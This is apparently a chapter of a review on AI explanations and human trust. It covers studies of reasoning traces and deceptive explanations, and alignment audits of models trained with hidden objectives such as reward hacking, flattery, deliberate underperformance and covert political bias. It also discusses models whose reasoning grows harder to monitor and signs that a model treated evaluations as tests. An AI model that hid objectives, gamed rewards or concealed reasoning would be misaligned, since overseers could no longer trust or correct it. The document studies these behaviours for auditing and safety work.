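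Clinicians can find shortcuts when that is their job. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician worked with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to build a detector for collapsed lungs. The clinician pointed out that the model might learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model could miss patients not yet treated. The agent reduced the partial correlation between collapsed lung and chest drains, a measure of this dependence, from 0.53 to 0.07 on the internal test cases. This clinician used medical knowledge to suspect the fault and, unlike those in the JAMA study, could have the model changed.

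### Irrelevant details and a discriminatory model

The heatmaps in the JAMA study contained evidence of the fault, but an explanation can omit such evidence and still seem informative. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) studied how such explanations affect lay people. The term "trust junk" predates the paper and refers to displays that raise trust without a meaningful connection to how a model works.

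Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. It was 93.7 percent accurate on the historical data because almost everyone had passed. Predicting success for everyone would have been more accurate, at 94.8 percent, because most of the Black men had passed, contrary to the model's predictions.

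Participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. Each participant received one of three randomly assigned amounts of information, all of it accurate.

| Group | Participants | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | the model's origin at a prestigious university, the candidate's profile and the prediction |
| Model | 27 | the same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy |
| Everything | 28 | all of the above, plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates |

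The charts covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

Participants in the Everything group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. They also wrongly followed the model more often, at 89.3 percent compared with 75.3 percent. They trusted the model significantly more than the Baseline group did, and were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups. Random highlights had also increased agreement with the fake-review detector, but in this study the added material was true and looked relevant.

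Many participants did not notice the discrimination. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the Baseline group raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias." Only three of the 83 participants showed a partial understanding of what drove the predictions, and nobody described it fully.

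Correll and colleagues gathered evidence on all three steps. Written answers show who noticed a problem, fairness ratings and descriptions of the model show what people inferred, and agreement shows whether they corrected the model's predictions. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for racial fairness was 3.9 in the Baseline group and 4.8 in each of the others, a significant difference between conditions. Ratings for gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The accuracy statistics seem to have made the model look fairer without raising agreement, which rose only with the charts and profiles. With fewer than 30 people per group, this pattern is only suggestive.

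The results compare groups, so they do not show whether the people who noticed discrimination then rejected more of the model's predictions. Participants supported the model by agreeing with its predictions and rating it favourably. Unlike participants in the tests of dog-breed classifiers, they did not decide whether anyone should use it.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, 2023) provides evidence that noticing a model's bias may not be enough to make decisions fair. Explanations helped people detect a direct bias, where the model used a protected feature such as race or sex, but not an indirect one, where it used another feature that stood in for the protected one. With both kinds of bias, explanations tended to make people agree more with the biased predictions, so they could make decisions less fair even when they improved detection.

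For indirect bias, telling people about the model's bias or about the link between the two features reduced this effect. They recognised unfairness better and made fairer decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that, in experiments where people classified fictitious tissue samples, warnings also made them less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. Most clinicians in the JAMA study did not know that this kind of bias existed, so they could have learned something from such a warning.

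## Explanations and audits of language models

The researchers who showed clinicians a biased pneumonia model suspected that written explanations might work better than heatmaps. A large language model can write an explanation for any answer it gives, so readers don't have to work out what a bright patch over the collarbones means. But they still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and a model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

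### Exam answers with and without explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well people catch such errors. The language model DeepSeek R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve most of the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers, four right and four wrong, were correct. Each correct judgment earned 25 cents on top of a $3 fee.

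The language model R1 writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Users of the leading commercial models usually see what appears to be a summary of the model's trace. Palod and colleagues compared five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other groups also saw the trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

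| Explanation | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accepted answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people given no explanation accepted right answers about 6 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided arguments, and 15 or 16 points with the other two kinds of explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but these figures don't support so sharp a contrast.

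The trace led people to accept many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. The two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about the same amount, so people accepted the same number of answers overall. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers.

All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points even if every judgment was independent. The benefit of the two-sided arguments on wrong answers is no larger than this standard error. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests.

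The choice of measure also matters. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shown in the last column of the table. They write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased it, but by this definition it was highest with no explanation. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people without an explanation did, but their false trust was lower because their acceptance of right answers was higher by a larger proportion. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, they would accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so 43.9 percent (58/132) of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

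As with the fake-review detector, the benefit of agreeing with the model depends on how often it is right. In this experiment the model was right half of the time, and people were about 60 percent accurate with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. If they accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score 72 percent with the trace and 66 percent with the two-sided arguments, compared with 90 percent if they accepted every answer.

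Participants had also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged 64.0 percent of the answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4 percent without an explanation. When they could not solve it, they did slightly better with the trace (58.9 percent) than with two-sided arguments (56.7 percent). When they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation, though there were few such cases. Two-sided arguments may therefore be most useful to people who know enough to weigh them.

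### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, 72.4 percent of the two-sided ones, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the traces.

This order is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from how the explanations were produced. R1 wrote the trace while working towards its answer. V3 wrote the one-sided argument after receiving only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. V3 had no information about how R1 had reached the answer, so such information cannot explain why participants felt they understood this.

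People also tended to rate explanations as helpful when they missed errors. The published percentages can be used to estimate how often people accepted wrong answers for each explanation rating.

| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted when helpful (%) | Wrong answers accepted when unhelpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 84 | 22 |
| Summary of the trace | 71 | 18 |
| Argument for the answer | 60 | 50 |
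| Arguments for and against | 45 | 50 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53 percent of the right answers but only 22 percent of the wrong ones, so a confusing trace apparently served as a rough warning. By the same estimate, about 56 percent of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45 percent of those with helpful ones.

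Participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so those who had accepted an answer may have rated its explanation more favorably. Even so, a developer who used the type of explanation that users found most helpful would pick the one-sided argument, the only type that raised acceptance of wrong answers.

### Arguments for false headlines

A stronger test gives people explanations that argue for something false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, an older language model, complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They got arguments for false headlines and against true ones by choosing the wrong opening. They called these explanations deceptive, but the researchers' instructions produced the deception, and the model need not have intended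 to mislead.

In the experiment, 589 participants rated statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from the AI system and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label saying that the statement was true or false, and others also saw an explanation. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Deceptive explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than wrong labels alone did.

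Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The rating scale may account for part of this difference. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by at most one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between explanations and bare labels avoids this problem because both pushed ratings in the same direction.

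Some participants seem to have noticed bad logic. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the label. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. But checking the logic doesn't reveal a false premise, and someone who doesn't know the facts can't tell that the premise is false. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant.

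The researchers selected explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words, so the experiment measures the effect of fairly good explanations. This limits the findings less now than when GPT-3 was new, because current models write much better.

### Fluent reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, as the weights of a linear fake-review classifier do. A language model's written reason is not guaranteed to be faithful, because the model generates it as more text, and training can reward reasons that people find satisfying whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer.

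Suppose a language model labels "Bigger than Chicago rooms" as fake and writes that the review lacks the detail a real guest would give. The reason is plausible and may be familiar to the reader. A developer could test it by changing "Chicago" to "Boston". If the label switched to genuine, the lack of detail could not have been the whole reason, because both versions are equally detailed. Researchers could check the machine-written hypotheses about name-dropping against hundreds of labelled reviews, but someone with one review and one reason has no comparable data to check against.

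A reasoning trace may be more faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes the trace first. But a model can do part of the work without writing it down, and it can write steps that the answer doesn't depend on. Palod and colleagues cite research that found traces were not always faithful, and other work that found correct traces and correct answers were only loosely related.

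Traces may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic group that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

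Faithfulness also differs from usefulness for checking an answer. In one of the exam problems, R1 needed the integral of x² cos x and obtained

(x² − 2) sin x + 2x cos x

Anyone who knows calculus can differentiate this expression and get x² cos x back. The check works even if R1 found the formula in a different way from the one it described. Conversely, the explanation "I called this review fake because it mentions Chicago" could be faithful and still leave a reader unsure whether the review is fake.

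A reader who can't do the check can only judge how the text sounds. Palod and colleagues chose people who would mostly be in this position. The arguments against an answer could still help them a little. R1's final answer to the integral problem was right, and V3's case against it consisted of mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying one that R1 had made. A careful reader might notice this without redoing the calculation, although the study did not test whether anyone did.

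### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A developer can question a language model thousands of times, change its inputs and look inside it. When researchers do this systematically to find unwanted behaviour, they call it an alignment audit. As in the tests with image classifiers, they can plant a fault in the model and see whether people who don't know what the fault is can find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams audit it. The objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how the model's answers were graded during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe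 and asking for tips. An auditor succeeds by finding the single motivation behind these habits.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging compared with the image experiments, in which uninformed participants mostly failed to reject the faulty classifier. But four teams and one model are too few for a general estimate. In another exercise from 2025, teams that could only use a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Teams also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools.

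Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that could start fresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool at a time. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

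The best tools changed how the agent prompted the model. With text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. With user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer, and the model continues it. In the more elaborate versions, a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results.

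| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6 |

The scoring behind these rates was lenient, because the agent could name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any one was right. A developer given such a list of ten would still have to find out which one to act on.

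Interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, helped only sometimes. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and concealed it less firmly, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On similar models that had learned from sample conversations, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. On models that concealed the behaviour more firmly, they lowered the rate by between three and four points. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

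Explanations did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of specific proposals to regulate AI, which the agent discovered in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that researchers can label, it discovered this in 8. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the pattern appeared. But when the agent used prefilling with a helper model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits without access to the model's internal activity.

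Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find this behaviour. User sampling with a helper model revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the audited model had learned it. When the audited model had to write the user's part, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

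User sampling worked here because it exposed something odd about the training data. If a language model were trained on the fake-review collection, a developer who asked it for a hundred hotel reviews would soon see that every hotel was in Chicago. Looking at the data would be quicker, but an outside auditor may not have access to it.

### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a finding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it resembles the trouble data scientists had with the spike in incomes at age 38. In one model, the planted behaviour was to write programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output format of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked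 for the cheating.

In other cases, the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could use prefilling, it often chose an opening the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. A helper model solved this problem by trying many inputs automatically.

Tools could also distract the agent. In audits where it read summaries of conversations from an automated testing program called Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. With the summaries, it found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The honesty tool often made models confess to problems they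 did not have, and the agent then investigated those confessions.

A skilled human team or a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might have used the same evidence better. The main tests all used one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours that researchers had planted. Faults that arise by accident may leave less distinct traces.

### Describing internal activity in words

Part of the gap exists because the evidence is a list of features, which someone has to interpret. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce readable text instead. A language model internally represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called an activation. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the numbers accurately.

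In symbols, let h be the activation, h̄ the average activation and ĥ the version that the second copy rebuilds. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

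A description can score well without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising large departures from that style. The descriptions still contain invented details, such as a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. These details are easy to check against the passage. A false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and try to confirm them in other ways.

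One such investigation looked into why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up faint cues that the user's first language was Russian. One question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then confirmed their suspicion by searching the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. The model had learned to guess a foreign language from an English question, a spurious pattern much like the "Chicago" cue.

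The descriptions can also contain things the model's written reasoning leaves out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test 16 percent of the time, although it never wrote this. Nobody can verify this interpretation directly, but it has some support because the signs appeared in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary conversations and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

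Anthropic also had an AI auditor use the method on the model with the hidden motivation from the 2025 exercise. The auditor found the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The test was hard because the auditor had no access to the model's training data. Tools that had succeeded earlier did so by helping the auditor trace the model's odd habits back to that data.

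The result is consistent with the poor performance of interpretability tools in the other benchmark. The agent in that benchmark had to identify what a model did, and clever prompting can often elicit the behavior. The chocolate recipes and the requests for tips were also easy to observe this way, but the auditor had to find a common cause to explain them. Internal activity may provide evidence of such a cause even when the model's answers do not.

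A description of a cause can fit all the available data and still be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and no example from the training data can show which label is correct. Only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man in another job, could show which one the unit responds to. The Chicago reviews have the same limit, because all the hotels are in one city.

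They argue that a claim about a model's internals is useful for debugging only if a test could prove it wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a rhyming couplet. The descriptions suggested that Claude had planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, but only incompletely.

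Anthropic's team has moved towards practical work of this kind. According to Lindsey, it previously aimed mainly at a full account of how models work, but now prioritises research that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says Anthropic's team changed partly because of concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and use monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

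Natural language autoencoders are of limited use for such monitoring because they generate hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation they describe. Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every step of a long transcript. An auditor therefore has to choose which steps to examine, and needs some suspicion about the model to choose well.

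## When an explanation can reveal a model's error

An explanation is more useful to an auditor who already suspects a fault. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for this, which applies equally to doctors and to readers of hotel reviews.

### The right answer, the output and the error

Their account uses three functions of a case x:

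f(x) = the right answer

g(x) = the model's output

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

A decision-maker mainly wants to know the correct label (f), while a developer mainly wants to know whether the model is wrong (z), in order to change the model (g). If there are only two labels and the person can see the model's output, they can work out f from z. For example, a reader who knows that the label "deceptive" is wrong also knows that the review is genuine.

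Most explanations depend only on the model g. LIME, for instance, runs the model on altered inputs and never uses the right answer. If someone who had never visited a hotel wrote exactly the same review as a real guest, the right answer would be different, but the highlights would be the same because the classifier and its input had not changed. The highlights therefore can't show whether the review is genuine. To judge which is more likely, a reader has to know something about hotels or about how people lie.

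Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from g can help a reader who has not seen the model's output work out what it was. They also prove that once the reader has seen the output, such an explanation cannot improve their understanding of f or z any further unless they bring knowledge of the task. They give the example of an alien who sorts documents by topic without understanding any human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the document is about sport.

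The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The case is new, so it is independent of the training data.
- The output is the best answer the model can give, and the model contains no further information that would improve it.
- The person's understanding is static. The result concerns one case at a time and does not cover someone who learns over many cases.

The second assumption does not fully hold for real models. If a review has almost as much green as red, the classifier's score was probably close to zero, and predictions with scores near zero tend to be wrong more often. A reader can use this without knowing anything about hotels. It seldom justifies reversing the label, though, because a classifier is usually right more than half the time even on these predictions.

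Guo and colleagues showed that explanations are useless to an ideal reasoner who already knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. This second proof shows that they also can't help someone who knows nothing about the task find errors. Explanations can help people in between, who know something about the right answer but not how the model works. For example, participants in the word-removal experiments knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and they learned from LIME that the classifier relied on it.

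### Two readers of the same highlight

Suppose two people check 100 reviews of New York hotels that a classifier has flagged as deceptive. The classifier is right about 80 of them. "Chicago" is the darkest red word in 25 of the reviews, and 15 of those are honest. Five of the other 75 are honest.

The first reader does not know whether "Chicago" should matter, so this reader can do no better than accept every flag and be right 80 times. The second reader knows that the word is irrelevant in these reviews and rejects the 25 flags that rest on it. This reader is right about 15 of those 25 and 70 of the other 75, for a total of 85. Both readers see the same highlights, but only the second knows enough to use them. The second reader still needs the highlights, because the text alone does not show which word led to the flag.

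Now suppose that only ten of the 25 "Chicago" reviews are honest, along with ten of the other 75. The classifier is still right 80 times, but the second reader now scores 10 + 65 = 75. In general, rejecting m flags of which a share w are wrong changes the number of correct decisions by

m(2w − 1)

This is positive only if w is above one half. Flags that depend on the word must therefore be wrong more often than right, so knowing that the word is irrelevant is not enough.

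Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest including information about f and z in the explanation, for example by stating how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important feature. The first reader could then reject the mistaken flags without understanding why they are mistaken. But a developer who had only reviews of Chicago hotels would calculate a high accuracy, which would mislead both readers in New York.

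Their paper distinguishes two kinds of useful knowledge. Knowledge of relevance is knowing whether a feature should count at all, and knowledge of mechanism is knowing in which direction it should count. The paper uses the word "Chicago" in two conflicting ways. In one passage it is a word that people know should not be used to detect deception, but in another it is a surprising clue that could teach people something new about how liars write.

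### Removing people's intuitions

To test the importance of such knowledge, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 crowd workers to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only an age and a level of education, which suggested opposite answers, as with a 24-year-old who had a master's degree. Participants saw a prediction, with the feature that had supposedly mattered more highlighted. For 106 of them, the researchers relabelled the features "A" and "B", so these participants could apply little of their own knowledge to the task.

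Participants who saw unnamed features agreed with 70.6 percent of the predictions, compared with 54.3 percent for the others. This fits the theory, since a person with no knowledge of the task has little reason to disagree. But the researchers made half of the predictions conflict with common beliefs about income, so people who held those beliefs were bound to agree less. Because the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, it cannot show that the people who disagreed were finding errors.

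A narrower comparison isolates the effect of the explanation among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction matched these beliefs and the explanation highlighted education, they agreed 90.7 percent of the time. When the explanation for the same prediction highlighted age, which made the reason look wrong, they agreed 83.6 percent of the time. This difference is statistically significant but small. When the prediction contradicted their beliefs, they agreed at most 25 percent of the time whichever feature was highlighted, so the prediction affected their agreement much more than the explanation did.

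Chen, Feng and colleagues caution that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. They see it as support for the converse, that researchers who state what people know about a task can begin to predict when explanations will affect those people.

### Reasons for overruling a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance*, listened to 26 people think aloud as they decided whether to follow a model. Most had experience with machine learning. Half predicted incomes from census data, and half picked the profession that matched an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the model's predictions, ten of which were right. Eight predictions came with LIME weights, and eight came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with its true label and the model's prediction.

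Participants overruled the model for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they thought hauling private goods pays well. Others thought a feature in the explanation should count differently. The rest saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as the model having been wrong about both similar cases.

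| Help | Income: accuracy (%) | Biographies: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Prediction and feature weights | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Prediction and two similar cases | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Model alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |

People shown similar cases did better than people alone or the model alone. The gain over unaided people was statistically significant only for the biographies, and the sample was small. Feature weights brought no significant gain on either task.

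The two kinds of explanation differed in their effect on participants who had been right on their own and then saw a wrong prediction. These participants stayed right 13 out of 31 times with feature weights and 24 out of 38 times with similar cases. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that feature weights disrupted people's own judgment, partly because the coloured words drew attention away from the rest of the text.

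Similar cases also come with true labels, which feature weights lack. They are therefore not computed from g alone, and the second theorem does not rule out that they help. When a prediction was wrong and the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, participants ended up with the right answer 20 times out of 23. When the prediction was wrong but the model had been right about both, they ended up with the right answer only 9 times out of 33. The model was never wrong about both similar cases when its prediction was correct, so two errors were an unusually clear warning.

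That warning depends on the training data containing similar mistakes. The two training reviews most like "Bigger than Chicago rooms" would be reviews of Chicago hotels, and the classifier would probably have labelled both correctly. A reader in New York might therefore become more confident in the false accusation.

### More correct explanations

An explanation can also misdescribe the model, and then even a knowledgeable reader may look for the error in the wrong place. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects people's understanding of a model. They showed 200 participants jagged curves that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on a peak or valley added to one short stretch, and a heatmap marked where to look. The heatmap overlapped the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending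 on the participant's group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the system's answers for 20 more.

| Overlap with the true stretch (%) | Average accuracy (%) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Developers of explanation methods therefore cannot assume that a small improvement in correctness will help users.

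Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 people who saw them predicted at least 80 percent of the answers, and many of the rest stayed near chance. At 55 percent overlap, 37 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the system worked, although their average accuracy was barely above chance.

This experiment tested people's grasp of g. The simulated system made no errors for participants to find, so f and g were identical. Chen, Feng and colleagues had proved only that explanations can improve a person's grasp of g if that person reasons perfectly. In the experiment, fewer than half of the participants learned to predict a simple system well, even though predicting a model is easier than finding its mistakes. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the model and the explanation separately, which would test whether people notice a bad pattern when the explanation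 shows it accurately.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person make a decision to the extent that it lets them check the model's answer, and that they don't need an accurate description of the model's reasoning. Their main example is a large maze, where finding the way out takes a long search. If a model draws its proposed path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works regardless of how the model found the path.

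Checking can make even a poor model useful. Suppose people can always tell when the model is right, accept those answers and solve the other cases themselves. If the model's accuracy is a and theirs is h on the cases it gets wrong, the combined accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h

In an example from the paper, the model is right 10 percent of the time and the person 80 percent of the time, which gives a combined accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent.

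Word highlights rarely reveal a model's error. Fok and Weld give two reasons why people struggle to find errors from a model's reasoning. The model may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so that nothing looks amiss, or a bad reason for a right answer, so that rejecting the answer is a mistake, as with many of the "Chicago" flags. Explanations also can't reveal errors that are due to chance. If two loan applicants have identical details and only one repays, no explanation based on those details can show which prediction was wrong.

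*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for the argument. In its first experiment, 340 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Half of the participants also saw the system's path to that exit, and every wrong path went through a wall. Seeing the path did not notably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate.

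Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort. In a simple version of the idea, let p be the chance that the suggestion is wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units. Checking is then worthwhile when

c < pL

A drawn path lowers c, especially in a large maze. The researchers' other experiments fit this account: overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. But they had built the paths so that every mistake was visible. The word "Chicago" in red doesn't show a person that the model is wrong, as a path through a wall does, however carefully they look.

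Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21, people given explanations did not outperform both people alone and the model alone. In three they did, but they also did when shown only the model's prediction and confidence. In the remaining five, explanations let people check the answer, and people working with the model did better than either alone. The pattern has no exceptions, which is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published.

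The study with similar cases is a possible counterexample to Fok and Weld's theory. Two training examples cannot prove what someone earns, yet they helped people do better than the model. Fok and Weld describe checking as a matter of degree, so they could say the examples allowed partial checking. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers rate how checkable an explanation is before seeing the results.

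Two experiments with experts fit the theory better. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products, each next to an image of a faultless one. All the workers saw the model's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. In a separate experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

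| Participants and help | Balanced accuracy (%) | Right predictions followed (%) | Wrong predictions overruled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 88.6 | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 96.3 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1 | 72.4 | 57.7 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 83.8 | 82.1 | 50.8 |

Heatmaps improved accuracy in both groups, but only the workers became better at catching the model's errors. A worker could compare the marked spot with a faultless product in a few seconds, which was almost enough to tell whether the prediction was right. The radiologists had no such comparison. They became more accurate because they followed correct predictions more often, even though they overruled fewer wrong ones.

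### Results across many studies

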